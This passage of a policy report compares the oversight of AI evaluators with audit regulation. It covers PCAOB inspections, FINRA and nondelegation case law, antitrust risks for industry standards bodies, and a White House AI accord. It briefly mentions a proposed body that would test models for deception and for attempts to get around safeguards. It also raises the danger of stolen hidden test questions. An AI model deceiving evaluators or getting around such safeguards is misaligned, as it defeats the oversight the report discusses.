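FASB's rules had made it too easy to keep special purpose entities out of a company's accounts. But its members work full-time and must give up their previous jobs, and the SEC can override its rules. Peer reviewers lacked this independence from the firms they judged. Congress was more willing to let private bodies write rules than to let them inspect auditors. That division is sensible for AI too, provided that the private rule-writers have secure funding and a supervisor who can overrule them.

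Parts of the old system also survive for private companies, where the AICPA still writes auditing standards and runs peer reviews of the firms that do the audits. The PCAOB began by adopting the AICPA's existing standards and replaced them gradually, so public control did not require a new set of standards at the outset.

### Did inspections make audits better?

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because, around 2002, investors had also become suspicious, companies were more careful, and the act imposed other duties.

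*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) uses the staggered start of PCAOB inspections to study their effect on investors' trust in company accounts. It measures how strongly a company's share price reacts when its profits differ from analysts' forecasts. The same surprise should move the price more if investors trust the accounts. The PCAOB began with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003 and started full inspections of all large firms in 2004. The comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose foreign auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting.

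After inspections began, share prices reacted significantly more strongly to profit surprises at the American companies than at the foreign ones. Reactions also strengthened among clients of small audit firms, which the PCAOB first inspected at different points over three years. This second comparison is more convincing because it does not require foreign companies to be similar to American ones. Two of the three researchers held posts at the PCAOB. The study measured investors' trust, which can rise without the accounts becoming more accurate.

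Some foreign governments would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, so *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. Before the inspection program there was no observable difference between the groups. The result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

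Governments that blocked inspections may have differed from the others in ways that affected later audits, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment. But it measures what auditors did, which the share-price study could not. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two other studies in which investors had more confidence in accounts after inspections of foreign auditors.

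During its 2004 inspections, the PCAOB found that Deloitte had allowed the same misclassification of debts in five audits. Deloitte searched the rest of its work and found three more, and the PCAOB alerted other firms, which led to further corrections. Inspection reports for 2003 to 2005 mentioned 84 restatements of company accounts, though inspections did not cause all of them. Peer reviewers, who concentrated on firm-wide procedures and published only a summary opinion, were less likely to prompt such corrections.

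Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that public inspections improved audits. They do not show whether the benefits exceeded the costs, which Gipper and colleagues say they did not test.

### A deficiency rate that fell too fast?

The PCAOB's own figures are a less reliable measure of progress. A serious deficiency means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, but the accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB also picks many audits because they look risky, so the deficiency rate among inspected audits probably overstates the rate among all audits.

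Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of the latest Big Four improvement arising by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%.

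Either the firms improved very quickly or the PCAOB became more lenient. The post favors the second explanation but calls it speculation. A firm can challenge draft findings before the PCAOB's board and then ask the SEC to review the final report, both in private. In 2025 all four reports had the same date. In 2026 two had a date in May, PricewaterhouseCoopers' was dated three weeks later, and Ernst & Young's was dated July 22. The later dates could mean that those two firms contested their findings.

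The board's new chairman took office in February 2026, after the inspection year had ended, so he could have been lenient only when the board reviewed the findings. Nobody has shown that the board removed a finding. PCAOB staff reported in October that audit quality had improved across a broad range of firms in 2025 (Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but the PCAOB's own strictness is in doubt. A better check will be whether companies audited by the Big Four correct their accounts less often over the next few years.

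### The case against the PCAOB

The PCAOB's budget for 2026 was $362.1 million. Listed companies had to pay $280.3 million of its levy and brokers another $25.7 million. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the levy "functions as a tax" (SEC (2026)). The extra work that auditors do to satisfy inspectors probably costs companies more than the levy, through higher audit fees. Critics often also count the cost of a separate rule that makes auditors test larger companies' financial controls, but Congress could repeal that rule without ending inspections.

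A second complaint is that inspections encourage box-ticking. Inspectors judge an audit largely from its files, so auditors have a reason to spend time on documentation instead of thinking about what could be wrong. In 2009, a group of accounting academics called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional". The evidence on audit quality makes "dysfunctional" too strong, but auditors do have this incentive. Inspection results mattered so much to KPMG that some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI evaluators would face a similar danger if people had enough reason to steal their supervisor's inspection plans or a developer's hidden test questions.

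Other critics thought the PCAOB was too soft. A 2010 article quoted by Gipper and colleagues described it as "slow to act, veiled in secrecy and weak". The PCAOB imposed 131 sanctions for 56 violations in its first ten years.

Regulation may also have made the market more concentrated. A small firm with two listed clients must prepare for inspection much as a larger one does, but has less fee income to cover the cost. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the act, although those that left tended to do worse audits than those that stayed. The dominance of the largest firms has other causes, chiefly mergers in the 1980s and 1990s and the collapse of Andersen. The Big Four now audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market.

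As Scholl notes, this concentration makes governments reluctant to destroy a large accounting firm. A supervisor of frontier AI evaluators would have this problem from the start, because banning one of perhaps four capable groups would remove a quarter of the supply. The supervisor would need penalties short of a full ban, such as barring an evaluator from one kind of test for a year.

### Who can dismiss the board

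Congress had tried to protect the PCAOB from political pressure. The SEC could remove a board member only for good reason, such as willful abuse of authority, and the president was usually understood to face the same limit in removing an SEC commissioner.

Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, challenged this structure after the PCAOB criticized its audits and began to investigate it. The firm sued with the Free Enterprise Fund, a group that campaigned for limited government, to stop the PCAOB from operating. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that two layers of job protection left the president unable to supervise officials who exercised executive power. Congress had called the PCAOB a private nonprofit corporation, but this did not affect the ruling because both sides agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional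 purposes.

The Court struck down the board members' protection from dismissal and left the rest of the act in force. The PCAOB kept all its powers, but the SEC can now dismiss its members at will. The accounting firms gained no direct control over their regulator, but they now have a reason to lobby the SEC, since a friendly commission can replace a hostile board.

SEC chairmen of both parties have used this power. In 2021 the SEC, under a Democratic chairman, removed PCAOB chairman William Duhnke. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, and Finance News Network's *SEC Appoints New Leadership to Audit Watchdog* reports that the SEC removed her. The SEC then advertised all five seats before they were vacant. The AICPA's chief executive called this "a clear indicator" to the remaining members that they would probably have to leave (CFO Brew, *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed*, 2026).

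Only one of them kept a seat. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four others, including Demetrios Logothetis as chairman, and Atkins promised "sensible, efficient oversight of auditors" (SEC (2026)). Logothetis spent forty years at Ernst & Young and retired in 2019. He has the knowledge of audits that a supervisor needs. His background also explains why the Columbia post says Congress should ask whether former Big Four staff stayed out of decisions on their old firms.

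In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that it did not belong in a budget bill. Under the House bill, the SEC would have inspected auditors itself, so abolition would not have restored self-regulation. But the SEC would have had to rebuild a specialist inspection staff while carrying out its many other duties.

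### The board at the end of 2026

The PCAOB is smaller and less assertive than it was two years ago. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, and its board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It planned to end 2026 with 817 staff, down from 864 a year earlier (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has delayed a new standard on firms' quality controls and plans to ask which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary (Mondaq 2026, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*).

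Some of this may be ordinary reform. Logothetis wants to modernize inspections, and the new strategy includes finding audit failures faster. In November the PCAOB reorganized its enforcement staff into five specialized units, including a Super Intelligence Unit named after the Trump administration's term for AI (Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026), in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*). But enforcement will now concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. This could leave out careless audits of companies that do not fail, and even Andersen's poor work for Enron did not cause demonstrable harm until the company collapsed.

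Auditors are also more willing to challenge the PCAOB. One large law firm told clients in July that there had "never been a better time" to contest inspection findings successfully. In November three accountants based in Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB, alleging that it exceeded the limits Congress set by demanding that they fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions (Perera (2026), in *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*).

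### Supervision that politics can weaken

Even after these cuts, the PCAOB is far stronger than the Public Oversight Board was. Its budget is more than thirty times as large, adjusted for inflation, its staff inspect the audits themselves, and the firms cannot cut off its money or refuse to hand over documents. It can also recover, because a later SEC can appoint a stricter board, which would inherit legal powers that the Public Oversight Board never had.

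The act requires yearly inspections of the largest firms, a public report on each and a levy to pay for the work, and all three continued through the recent changes in 2025 and 2026. But the SEC had discretion over the board's budget and membership, and both changed within months of new leadership at the SEC. A law creating a supervisor for AI auditors should therefore specify the frequency of inspections, the duty to publish and a minimum level of funding, so that weakening them would take a vote in Congress.

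A statute can make lenient inspections easier to detect, though it cannot guarantee strict inspectors. It could require each report to include the number of serious findings the staff proposed, the number the board removed and the reasons for removing them. If the PCAOB had to do this, nobody would need to guess from the dates on Ernst & Young's report. The supervisor could also publish its results in enough detail for outsiders to compare them with later failures. For AI, outsiders would compare each evaluator's conclusions with its clients' later incidents.

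A body that can fine people and end careers should answer to someone voters can replace, which was the Supreme Court's main concern in 2010. But political control is riskiest when one appointing authority controls all the supervision. In AI, a state registry of auditors, the European AI Office and a federal supervisor could all examine the same evaluator, so a new administration in Washington could weaken the federal supervisor without stopping the other two. Developers would have to put up with some duplication, and they would probably ask Congress to override the states.

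## Self-regulatory organizations and the limits the law sets on them

Congress ended self-regulation for the auditors of listed companies in 2002 but kept it for stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, still writes rules for American brokerages, inspects them and disciplines violators. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned one of their own. Hassabis wants federal supervision, whereas the three companies' version would start without it, so different parts of American law limit the two plans.

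### How FINRA works under the SEC

According to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024), a federal court concluded that expelling a brokerage from FINRA effectively bars it from the industry, because nearly every brokerage has to belong to FINRA.

FINRA drafts its own rules but must file them with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Some routine changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them.

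A brokerage accused of misconduct gets a hearing before a FINRA panel. It can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself if FINRA fails to. The industry pays for FINRA, but public governors outnumber industry governors on its board 12 to 10.

FINRA's members cannot leave and a federal agency supervises it, advantages that most private bodies lack, but critics still find it too lenient. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting judged that at least 13 deserved the label, though SLCG works for securities litigation firms,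 which benefit when regulators look weak.

### Two coal laws

American courts limit how much government power Congress can give to private parties. This limit, the private nondelegation doctrine, began with *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), a Supreme Court case about regulating the coal industry.

A 1935 act of Congress tried to stabilize the coal industry with a code on prices, wages and hours. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners, the agreement bound every producer that had accepted the code. Producers had little choice but to accept it, because those that refused paid a 15% tax on their coal, while those that accepted got nine-tenths of the tax back. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because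 it let large producers regulate competitors whose interests were opposed to theirs. The Court also rejected the labor rules on other grounds.

Congress tried again in 1937 with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were as self-interested as before, but they now worked under the commission, which made the final decision.

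### Racehorses, a brokerage and phone bills

The doctrine then went almost unused for decades, until a 2020 law on horse racing brought it back into use. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act gave a private corporation power to make and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the corporation's rules if they were consistent with the law, even if the FTC would have preferred different ones.

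In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the corporation was not subordinate to the FTC. Congress responded by giving the FTC power to repeal, add to or modify the rules, as Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan recounts in the court's 2024 opinion. In that opinion, the court accepted the new rulemaking process but struck down the corporation's enforcement powers, because the corporation decided on its own whom to investigate, search, charge and penalize.

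FINRA faced a similar challenge from Alpine Securities, a small brokerage. FINRA had accused Alpine of ignoring an order to stop certain practices and tried to expel it through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine would probably win on this point and temporarily barred FINRA from expelling it before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the National Law Review, the court was concerned that FINRA could shut a firm out of the securities business "without governmental superintendence or control".

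The ruling was preliminary and did not stop FINRA from continuing its case. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it would force the firm to close, which a later SEC decision could not undo.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service in places such as rural areas and schools. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then sets the rate that phone companies must pay. Challengers argued that the FCC simply accepted the company's figures. The Court replied that it is enough if a private recommendation "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026).

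The Supreme Court then sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider. The courts still disagree, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* describes. In December 2025, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, upheld the law because the FTC has the final say on both rules and enforcement. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again accepted the rulemaking but rejected the enforcement, reasoning that the FTC reviews penalties too late to be in charge. Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the summary site Legis1.

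### The working test

The cases agree that a private body may exercise public power only if it stays subordinate to a government agency. In practice, a court is likely to ask:

1. Can the agency reject or rewrite the body's rules before they bind anybody?
2. Can the agency reverse a severe penalty before it does damage that a later ruling could not repair?
3. Does the agency control investigations and charges, or does it only review the result?

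The answers to the first two questions should be yes. Courts disagree on whether review at the end is enough, so a careful legislature would let the agency take over or stop an investigation.

This test concerns legal power, so an agency can pass it while supervising badly. Suppose Congress gave three officials the right to veto every rule of a private AI regulator, and they approved every rule within a day without reading it. *Consumers' Research* suggests that this could be constitutional, even though the officials would be unlikely to notice mistakes in the rules.

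### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a body with federal oversight and mostly industry funding. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would set benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class", and developers would voluntarily share such models with it up to 30 days before release. It would test them for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards, working with government agencies and national laboratories on security matters. It would start with tests developed in consultation with the developers and later write its own secret ones.

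While participation is voluntary, the body has no government power, so no delegation problem arises. But Hassabis wants the system to become compulsory once the tests prove reliable. A frontier model would then have to pass the tests before anyone could deploy it in the United States, and three of the body's decisions would need government approval.

The benchmark thresholds would determine which companies the law binds. Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who proposed a FINRA for AI three months before Hassabis did, would have the supervising agency decide which companies to cover. He warns that established developers would write the rules in their own favor if they made the decision. For now, he would include any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models exceed.

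The tests would also be rules, and Hassabis expects them to be updated perhaps every quarter. If the body used a fast track like FINRA's for routine changes, a developer could argue that a new test had taken effect without the agency's approval. The agency could instead approve each test's subject, scoring method and pass mark, and let the body change the questions at any time.

The body's most delicate decision would be to block a release. Suppose Calder submits Heron 30 days before launch, and on day 28 the body finds that Heron gives useful help with a dangerous pathogen. If the body's refusal immediately barred Heron from the market, Calder would cite the Alpine ruling. If the refusal took effect only after a long government review, Calder could launch in the meantime.

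Congress could avoid this by itself banning the sale of any frontier model until a federal official clears it. The private body would only test the model and send the official a recommendation. The official would need a short deadline, and Calder would need a quick appeal. The government could also argue that a delay of a few weeks differs from closing a brokerage, since Heron can still launch afterward. Calder would answer that a few weeks matter when rivals release new models every few months. A court might accept either argument.

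Hassabis says little about who would hear appeals or punish a developer that broke the rules, but Thomas fills in much of this. In his design, the supervisor would approve every rule, the budget and board appointments. It would also hear appeals and could enforce the rules directly. If the body failed to write a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write one, which would give developers a reason to draft a reasonable rule before the supervisor drafted a worse one.

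The design has to avoid too much government control as well as too little. Alpine argued that if FINRA was really part of the government, its officials held their posts unconstitutionally, because nobody had appointed them as the Constitution requires. The court did not decide this claim. An AI body that Congress created and whose board the government picked could face the same argument, since the PCAOB counted as part of the government despite its private form. Thomas wants only the board to be able to remove its own members, which would shield them from political pressure now that the president, under *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But a skeptical court might take that rule as a sign that the agency is not really in charge.

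Choosing a supervisor is also hard. Kahn describes a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan to put an AI body under the SEC. The SEC has long experience with self-regulatory organizations but little ability to judge whether a model could help make a weapon. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and has the relevant expertise, but it is not a regulator, and its director resigned in July after about three months. Thomas would build the supervisor from part of CAISI, which seems the better choice if Congress gives it stable funding and leadership.

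In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), Hassabis said he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. A draft executive order to create a supervised body then stalled inside the Trump administration. Even if signed, the order could not have made membership compulsory for every frontier developer, as Hassabis wants, because only Congress could do that.

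### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on a standards body. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

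The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The companies had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources to do all the testing frontier models need.

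The working group has considered Sriram Krishnan, the former White House adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who held a senior science post under President Biden, for leading roles. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was on a list of possible scientific advisers, although the group had not contacted everyone on its lists. Barnes knows the subject well, but METR is one of the evaluators the authority might certify, so she would have to stay out of any decision on METR or its competitors.

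The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. News outlets had reported no launch by early December. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the authority would have.

| Question | FINRA | Hassabis's body, once compulsory | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
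| Can a company refuse to join? | Not if it deals in securities with the public | It could not deploy a frontier model in the United States without passing the tests | Yes |
| Who approves the rules? | The SEC | A federal agency would have to | The authority itself |
| Who can overturn a decision? | The SEC, then the courts | A federal agency, then the courts | No public body, apart from courts in a private lawsuit |
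| Main legal risk | Penalties that take effect before SEC review | Delegation of government power | Antitrust |

Without government power, the Standards Authority has no delegation problem. *Carter Coal* concerned a federal law that forced producers to obey their competitors, and no law would force anyone to obey this authority. Congress could later adopt the authority's 2027 standards as law without creating a delegation problem, because it would be making its own decision about a document it could read. But if Congress required developers to follow those standards "as amended from time to time", the authority's members could change the law for their rivals without anyone in government agreeing. An agency would then need to approve each new version.

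### A boiler letter and an electrical code

Competitors that write rules for their own market risk violating the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards because they help customers compare products, but two Supreme Court cases show how even a respectable standards body can run into antitrust problems.

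The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which most American states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices until a small company, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a time delay and won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted an answer implying that such devices were unsafe, which ASME sent on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople showed it to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

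In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable, by six votes to three. ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. The Court reasoned that liability would give ASME a strong reason to police its volunteers, which only ASME could do.

The Standards Authority could easily repeat this mistake. For example, a hospital might ask whether a small developer's model meets the standard, and an engineer on loan from OpenAI might draft the reply. If the reply is wrong and the small developer loses sales as a result, the authority may have to pay triple damages even if its directors never saw the reply. Employees of competing developers should therefore not interpret the standards, and the authority should publish its interpretations with reasons and allow appeals.

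*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and wanted the code to allow it. An expert panel approved the proposal, but the full membership of the association that publishes the code still had to vote on it. Steel tubing companies, led by Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. Many knew so little about the subject that group leaders told them how to vote by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

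Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2, because the association was a private body that included people with an economic interest in restraining trade. Following the letter of the voting rules did not protect the steel companies. The Court contrasted their conduct with standards based on objective expert judgment and on "procedures that prevent the standard-setting process from being biased".

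The ruling could affect how the Standards Authority certifies evaluators. If its founding companies denied certification to an evaluator for publishing a harsh report on one of them, the evaluator could argue that its customers had combined to boycott it. Unlike Indian Head, it might find it hard to prove which sales it had lost, since there are so few buyers.

An agreement to slow down AI development would be even riskier legally. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Hassabis suggests that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. But the Sherman Act exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to produce less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition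 itself was bad for safety. Developers that agreed to delay their models would need an exemption from antitrust law.

They have a few ways to reduce the risk:

- A 2004 law limits antitrust damages to the actual loss, instead of triple, for standards organizations that notify the government of their work. It covers organizations with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal, and it does not protect their member companies.
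- The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which Thomas says would shield them from antitrust liability.
- Congress could write an exemption for safety coordination, as Thomas would prefer.
- Close government supervision can displace antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) that investors could not bring an antitrust case over commission rates that the SEC supervised.

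The federal supervision that would settle the delegation question would therefore also help with antitrust. Starting without the government may have been faster for the three companies, but it exposes them to more legal risk, which grows as their standards become more influential.

### Excluded rivals and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs safety rules but objects to the largest companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies and would benefit from lighter rules, but Hydrolevel and Indian Head had similar commercial interests and still won their cases.

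Supporters can answer that the rules would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt startups and academics below the threshold and count anyone who reached it as a frontier developer. The exemption would protect small companies from the cost of testing today, but it wouldn't help a company that reaches the threshold in two years and finds that its competitors have already written the tests around their own products.

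Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a more specific complaint. A standard might require a developer to monitor users, repair a safeguard within a day of learning about a flaw, or withdraw a dangerous model. Google can do all of this with a model on its own servers, but a developer that has published its weights cannot do any of it reliably, because users hold their own copies and can train the safeguards away.

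Such a requirement could be good safety policy and also remove a group of competitors from the market. Courts would look at the reasons for it and the procedure used to adopt it. A fairer standard would state the required result, for example that a skilled user cannot get step-by-step help with listed pathogens even after trying to remove the safeguards. Open models would probably fail more often, but because of a measured danger rather than how their developers distribute them. Closed models should face the same test, since thieves can steal their weights.

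According to 李, the authority might initially leave out Meta and many open-weight developers, but could apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. Exemption would save them money but give them no part in setting the thresholds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not seem to want a place in the authority anyway. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

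Thomas would leave open-weight models to the public supervisor, which would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. Companies that deployed one would attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without voting on them, as foreign companies already do when they list on American stock exchanges. Denying them a vote is easier to defend when a government agency approves each rule, as in his design, than it would be if three American competitors made the rules alone.

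Some critics doubt that an industry body can ever write neutral standards. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose that only non-industry money pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. They would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. This would reduce the danger of another *Allied Tube*, because people with no product to protect would write the criteria. They also suggest multi-year contracts that tie each company's funding to model access, including access to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

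### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September has four layers of control: an outside audit, monitoring of each model's abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

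The accord gave no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists the dates, and the last column of the list shows who could tell whether a company had kept each promise.

| Date | What each company promised | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company |
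| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The public, if the company names the auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Anyone who reads the announcement |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The internal team and the auditor |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The directors |

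An auditor could thus start work a month before the company must have the standards the auditor would check. The White House statement quoted by CNA (2026) says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

No public official has to check any of this. The accord designates no supervising agency, sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audit reports, according to the National Law Review. The auditor reports to a board committee, and if the committee ignores a serious finding, no one else has to be told. The task force can ask questions at its next meeting, and a reporter may notice that a company has announced no auditor. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving customers, which might cover breaking a clear public promise, but the promises in the accord are so loose that it would be hard to prove a company broke them.

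The accord delegates no government power, so the horseracing and brokerage cases do not affect it. Antitrust law still applies to the companies' regular meetings, even though the president signed the document. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had knowingly gone along with their joint program to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. Under that precedent, six competitors face little legal risk for agreeing to test for biological risks, but they would face more if they agreed on release dates.

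Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could use the Standards Authority to fill some of the accord's gaps, for example by certifying the auditors. The other signatories, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, would not have to accept its certificates. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new AI oversight before they signed the accord. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

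## Laws that require AI audits or license AI auditors

The White House accord depends on the goodwill of the companies that signed it. Legislators can go further by requiring companies to have audits and by controlling who may perform them. American law does both for listed companies, which must publish audited accounts and may hire only auditors registered with the PCAOB. State and city laws on AI have so far done one or the other.

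| Law | Must a company have an audit? | Who may perform it? | Which standards must the auditor follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, if it uses certain hiring software | Anyone independent of the employer and the software's maker | A set calculation, but no professional standards |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer | An independent party with relevant expertise | "Generally accepted auditing standards" and best practices |
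| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | Registered auditors, for audits tied to state law | Widely recognized industry standards, where any exist |

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

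The city's rules set out the main calculation. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 male applicants for an interview (40%) and 45 of 150 female applicants (30%). The auditor divides 30% by 40% and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. Any two competent auditors with the same records would get the same number, so the calculation meets the accountants' test of measurability.

Local Law 144 does not set a passing score, however. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has met its duty under the law and can keep using the tool. Job applicants would have to challenge the tool under a different law.

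The city was also much less exact about which tools need an audit. Its rules require one only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its recruiters give the score slightly less weight than the résumé. The rules exclude auditors who helped build or sell the tool or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But they set no qualifications for auditors, and the city named no body to write standards for them, accredit them or review their work.

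Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law. An employer that considers its tool exempt has nothing to publish, and an outsider cannot tell it apart from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

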